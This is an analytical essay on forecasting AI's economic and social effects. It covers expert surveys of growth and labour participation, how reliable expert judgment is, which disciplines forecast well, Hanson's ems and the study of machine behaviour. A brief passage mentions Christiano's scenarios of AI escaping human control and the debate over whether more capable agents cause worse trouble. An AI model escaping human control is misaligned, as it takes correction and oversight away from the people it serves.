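On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Participants then made forecasts for 2030 and 2050, overall and for each scenario. The table gives the median answers for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% in early 2026.

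| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

For the years up to 2030, all three groups expected growth of 2.5%, slightly more than the 2% or so in most official forecasts. In the rapid scenario they expected 3.3% to 3.7%. Even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the typical expert expects growth similar to the postwar boom, far below the 18% or 30% that some growth models produce. The economists wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to hold growth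 back.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would eliminate about ten million jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The economists expected labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points in that scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which the team rounded down. They acknowledge that the two scenarios may also differ in ways unrelated to AI.

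The economists also expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. That share last reached 80% in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper.

The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, and for participation in 2050 from 45.5% to 61%. A ministry that planned only for 55% participation would be ignoring much of that range.

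The panel may also be unrepresentative. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and less often cited than those contacted, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. The team weighted the answers by experience and region, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes some economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts. Participants could also see past data as they answered, and the team thinks this may have made their forecasts more like the past.

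### Disagreement over AI or over its effects

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that published growth forecasts differ so much mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists don't. The economist Tom Cunningham had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues could test this idea because each participant gave both a probability for the rapid scenario and a forecast of what would happen in it.

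If a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a probability p and expects growth of g with it and h without it, their overall expectation is pg + (1 − p)h. Two forecasters can disagree about AI, by having different values of p, or about the economy, by having different values of g and h. In the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, disagreement about AI accounted for 0.3% of the total variance and disagreement about the economy for 16.1%. The rest was uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed in their own forecasts. For participation in 2050, the two shares were 0.2% and 39.7%.

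The team concludes that experts disagree mostly about the effects of AI rather than about how likely rapid progress is, and this seems true of the people they asked. But the result depends on those people expecting modest effects. Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts are almost the same, at 2.51% and 2.62%. If both expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20%, the same probabilities would produce forecasts of about 4.2% and 5.9%. In an example the team invented to explain the method, rapid progress brings growth of 6% or 8%, and disagreement about how likely it is matters more than disagreement about its effects. Cunningham may therefore still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

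Two participants may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. One might picture superb software and clumsy robots, and the other might picture both working well. The calculation would count this difference as a disagreement about the economy, although it is about AI. The team read the participants' written explanations and thinks the problem is small.

### A standing panel

A single survey can't show whether experts learn from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that answers new questions every month. Its members are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

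In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance instead of 10%, and still expected growth of 2.5% by 2030. The panel's computer scientists expected larger effects. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario was 50%, compared with 55% for the economists. But the middle half of the computer scientists' forecasts ranged from 30% to 57%, so the two professions differed much less from each other than the computer scientists did among themselves.

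The panel has been too cautious about AI itself. In late 2025 its members forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had together solved three, though no single model had solved more than one.

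Other results point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in April and May 2026 predicted that AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. It also notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many people's forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

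Experts who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its effects on society, because a forecaster can be too cautious about the technology and too bold about its effects, or the reverse. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looked back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, well before AI 2027. The scenario's technical predictions, such as text predictors turning into chatbots and then agents, largely held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not.

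The panel's questions cover some of these matters. In the spring of 2026, 68% of the experts and 51% of the superforecasters expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, while 58% of the experts expected it to make people better at difficult decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round with a question on whether any of the ten largest economies would become less democratic. The democracy question is easier to score than the one about relationships, and the results could eventually show whether the experts who understand AI best are also the most accurate at predicting its political effects.

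A large survey of AI researchers gives another reason for caution about expert opinion on the long run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review attributes the gap to the time it takes to put new technology to use, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so many of the researchers apparently gave different answers to nearly the same question because of its wording. Both dates had also shifted since a survey one year earlier, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

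### When expertise can be trusted

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared studies of experts in many professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters were reliable, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers were not. He thought this had more to do with their tasks than with the people themselves. Experts do better when conditions are stable, the same kind of problem keeps coming back, they find out whether they were right, and they don't have to predict what other people will do.

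Gary Klein admired the intuition of experienced fire officers, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying mistakes in judgment, but in 2009 they reached a similar view. They agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient reacts to a drug, whereas a radiologist may never hear whether a diagnosis was correct. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

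The long-run effects of AI meet neither condition well. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain every day gets about 11,000 results in thirty years, while someone who makes thirty-year forecasts waits most of a career for the first result. Lucas's argument also gives reasons to expect old regularities to break when AI changes what people can do.

These conditions apply to intuitive forecasts, but not to all forecasts. The demographers who came close to predicting the world's population in 2000 calculated it from births and deaths rather than relying on intuition. An economist can likewise work out what follows from an explicit assumption without having seen the outcome before, and readers can check each step before the outcome is known.

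In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used Shanteau's findings to judge predictions about AI, including a collection of 95 predictions of when it would match people. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older ones that had already failed. A common prediction was that AI would match people 15 to 25 years later. They also examined five famous predictions in detail. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance on several problems of AI in one summer. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field, which proved more accurate than many researchers' forecasts of the time. The three concluded that expert judgment about when AI would match people was poor, that explicit models deserved more trust, and that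 nearly everyone should be less certain.

Their conclusion is more than a decade old, and conditions have changed. AI researchers now have regular trends in computing power and test scores, and can check their forecasts against a new model every few weeks. If Shanteau was correct, specialists should now be better than outsiders at forecasting AI's abilities a year or two ahead, which is roughly what Todd found. Forecasters do not yet get similar feedback on AI's effects on families or parliaments.

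### What each discipline can forecast

Some disciplines come closer to meeting the two conditions than others. Economists get a lot of feedback, since statistical offices publish growth figures every three months, but they are still not good at predicting sudden changes. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that professional forecasters had predicted, a year in advance, only two of 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s. The effects of smaller interventions seem to be more predictable. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports a test in which language models read the plans of experiments from 39 economics papers and forecast 3,068 results. Their forecasts were much more accurate than always predicting no effect or using the average effect in the other papers. The ranges they gave also contained the true result about as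 often as they should have.

Economists can also overlook effects that prices don't reflect. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that forecasts such as Acemoglu's add up savings on individual tasks and leave out a society's shared knowledge. Suppose accountants stop discussing odd cases on a public forum because an AI system answers their questions in private. Each accountant saves time, and the forecast counts this as a gain. But nobody writes down the odd cases any more, so ten years later there may be less for people or AI systems to learn from.

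Anthropologists are more used to looking for changes of this sort. In 1952 Lauriston Sharp described what steel axes did to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Queensland. Only grown men had made and owned stone axes, so women, who used them most, for cutting firewood, had to borrow them from a husband or male relative. The men got the stone through trading partners far to the south, whom they met at yearly gatherings. Missionaries then gave steel axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and the young. Older men sometimes had to borrow an axe from people who used to borrow from them, and they had less reason to keep up the trade and the gatherings. The steel axe did what its users wanted, and an economist who measured the time it took to cut wood would have seen only an improvement. However, Sharp wrote with hindsight, and anthropologists have rarely made forecasts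 that someone could score.

Political scientists have a better record on some questions. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that could distinguish countries headed for civil war or government collapse from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. It used only a few facts about each country, such as its type of government and infant mortality rate. Because such crises are rare, most of the countries that a model like this flags will stay stable.

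Historians seldom forecast. Peter Turchin, who was trained as an ecologist and looks for cycles in historical data, is an exception. In 2010 he predicted that political instability in the United States would rise and peak around 2020. He deserves some credit for this, but one success with a loosely defined outcome is weak evidence for his method.

Forecasting researchers study how to ask questions and combine answers, whatever the subject. Their best-tested result is the accuracy of superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It also reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a large forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026. This success may not carry over to forecasts about a society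 with loyal AI, because those forecasts are all conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists consulted for the article thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

The table compares eight disciplines. The last column covers whether the patterns each discipline relies on would still hold if many of the actors were AI systems.

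| Discipline | What it can forecast | Tested record | Do its regularities depend on human actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Effects of prices, taxes and costs; national totals a year or two ahead | Good on small interventions, very poor on recessions | Partly: budgets limit everyone, but theories of saving and work assume people |
| History | The range of possible outcomes; how slowly institutions respond | Hardly any scored forecasts | Mostly |
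| Ecology | Whether a newcomer will establish itself | Screening catches most invasive plants, with many false alarms | No, but they assume living things that breed |
| Sociology and anthropology | What may happen to status, trust and habits | In one tournament, social scientists did no better overall than the public | Heavily |
| Political science | Which countries are at risk of crisis; slow military changes | Good two years ahead, mixed over 25 years | Mostly, because people vote, rebel and obey |
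| Complexity science | Whether a system is close to a sudden change; the general shape of an outcome | Few scored forecasts about society | Less than most: the mathematics covers any actor whose rules are known |
| Machine learning | The cost and abilities of AI systems | Good on steady trends, too cautious about several tests | Little, though progress depends on what people invest |
| Forecasting research | How to ask, combine and score forecasts | Strong up to about a year, thin beyond that | The methods don't, but the base rates do |

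The disciplines with the best forecasting records tend to study things that matter less for the long run, or changes that AI has already gone through. A ministry that wanted to know whether voters will still control their government in 2056 would turn to political science, history and sociology, but the patterns these disciplines have found depend most on the actors being human. It would still be a mistake to ask machine-learning researchers instead just because they have forecast test scores better.

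### Social science for new kinds of agents

The economist Robin Hanson thinks existing social science applies to new kinds of agents. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he supposed that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers, and used standard theories to work out what kind of society these copies, or "ems", would form. Owners can copy a good worker as often as they like, so the number of workers grows until wages fall to about the cost of running one more copy. Workers in Restrepo's model end up earning what a computer would cost for the same reason. Hanson also forecast crowded cities and an economy that doubles every month or so.

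He thinks people who say everything will be different have usually not tried to apply what we already know. Social scientists built their theories to cover very different countries and centuries, and many of the theories hardly mention human nature.

Good evidence supports part of this. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people would buy less of something when its price rose even if they chose at random. Suppose shoppers with €10 each pick any quantity of apples they can afford, with every amount equally likely. At €1 an apple they buy five on average, and at €2 they buy two and a half. Because the pattern comes from the budget rather than the shoppers' psychology, it should hold for AI systems too. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs make random offers in a market, forbidding only trades at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade,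 about as much as human traders did.

But ems are the easiest case for Hanson's argument because they are copies of people, so they would still get bored, want respect and fear death. AI systems need not have these traits, and much of social science depends on them. Economists assume, for instance, that people value their free time, so it takes higher wages to draw more of them into work. A software agent works for as long as its owner pays for the electricity. Theories of strikes, elections and revolutions depend even more on what people resent and what they will risk.

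The two sides have disagreed about the economics of principals and agents, which studies how someone (the principal) can get a better-informed helper (the agent) to act in the principal's interest. In 2019 Hanson replied to Christiano's scenarios of AI escaping human control by arguing that this research gives no reason to expect cleverer agents to cause much worse trouble. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research and disagreed with Hanson about what it shows. They wrote that its models rarely include an agent much more capable than its principal, and that small changes in the assumptions often change the results. A lack of alarming results about a situation is not reassuring if nobody has modelled it.

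Assuming that AI is loyal settles only part of this dispute. A loyal system would not exploit its user's ignorance, but the user might still be unable to tell good work from bad, and a firm might sign a contract it can't enforce against a rival's software.

Hanson seems right to start with standard theory, and his critics are right that it can't be adopted wholesale. For each pattern the theory describes, a forecaster can ask whether it comes from a limit on every actor, such as a budget or a shortage of land, or from human nature. The prediction that cheap copies push down the price of work follows from such limits. The prediction that citizens will revolt if that price falls too far depends on human nature, but it may also hold, because the citizens will still be human.

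### Machine behaviour

We cannot learn how AI systems will act in groups from human psychology, so researchers have to study the systems themselves. Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors proposed a science of "machine behaviour" in *Nature* in 2019. They noted that engineers who build AI mostly test whether it does its job. Biologists ask broader questions about animals, and they do so without direct access to what an animal is thinking.

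Rahwan and his co-authors borrowed four questions from Niko Tinbergen, who helped found the study of animal behaviour. For the petrol pricing software in Germany, the questions would be roughly these: How does the program choose a price? How did it learn to choose that way from past sales? What does this way of pricing do for the station's owner that makes the owner keep the program? Which earlier programs did its makers build on? Researchers could ask these questions about a single machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. Rahwan and his co-authors also warned against treating machines as if they were animals or people, since machines may behave in ways that no living thing does.

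Much of the research on Wikipedia's bots and on groups of AI agents already fits this description. It is hard to use for long-run forecasts because its subject keeps changing. Herring gulls behave much as they did when Tinbergen watched them in the 1940s, but an AI model is obsolete within a year or so. A few general findings might outlast the model, such as those about what happens when thousands of copies make the same decision at once. Researchers could find out which findings last by predicting how the next generation of models will behave before its release, and then checking. Doing so every year would give the new field the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need.

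### What combining disciplines gains

No discipline covers the whole question, so it seems obvious that forecasters should combine several, though the measured gains are fairly small. In the social scientists' tournament, multidisciplinary teams were slightly more accurate. Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons in 2001 and found that averaging several forecasts reduced the error by 12.5% compared with the typical single forecast. Most of the forecasts were short-range, and many were about the economy.

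Some people also combine many different ideas on their own. In his early study of political experts, Tetlock found that such people, whom he called foxes, forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea.

Combining forecasts from several disciplines reduces errors that differ between disciplines, but does very little about an error they all share. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how far they are spread around their own average. In the rapid scenario, the median growth forecasts were 3.5% from the economists, 5.3% from the AI specialists and 4.0% from the superforecasters. Their average is about 4.3% and their variance is about 0.58. If growth turns out to be 4.5%, the three groups' average squared error is 0.63 and that of the combined forecast is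 0.05. If growth turns out to be 15%, the figures are about 115.8 and 115.2. Averaging removes the same 0.58 in both cases, which is over 90% of the error in the first case and about 0.5% in the second.

Experts could also talk to each other instead of having their answers averaged. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe for humanity by 2100. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

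The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would have severe effects, such as a collapse in population or life satisfaction. So the discussion did show the participants that they disagreed mainly about how soon and how suddenly things might go wrong.

Combining forecasts helps more when panel members are likely to err differently. Economists and AI specialists both learn a lot from charts of steady trends, so they may make similar mistakes. A historian of empires or an anthropologist who has watched a village get its first steel axes might make worse forecasts on average and still improve the panel's, if their errors ran in a different direction. Karger and colleagues did not recruit historians or anthropologists as groups, so nobody knows whether their forecasts would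 have differed from the economists'.
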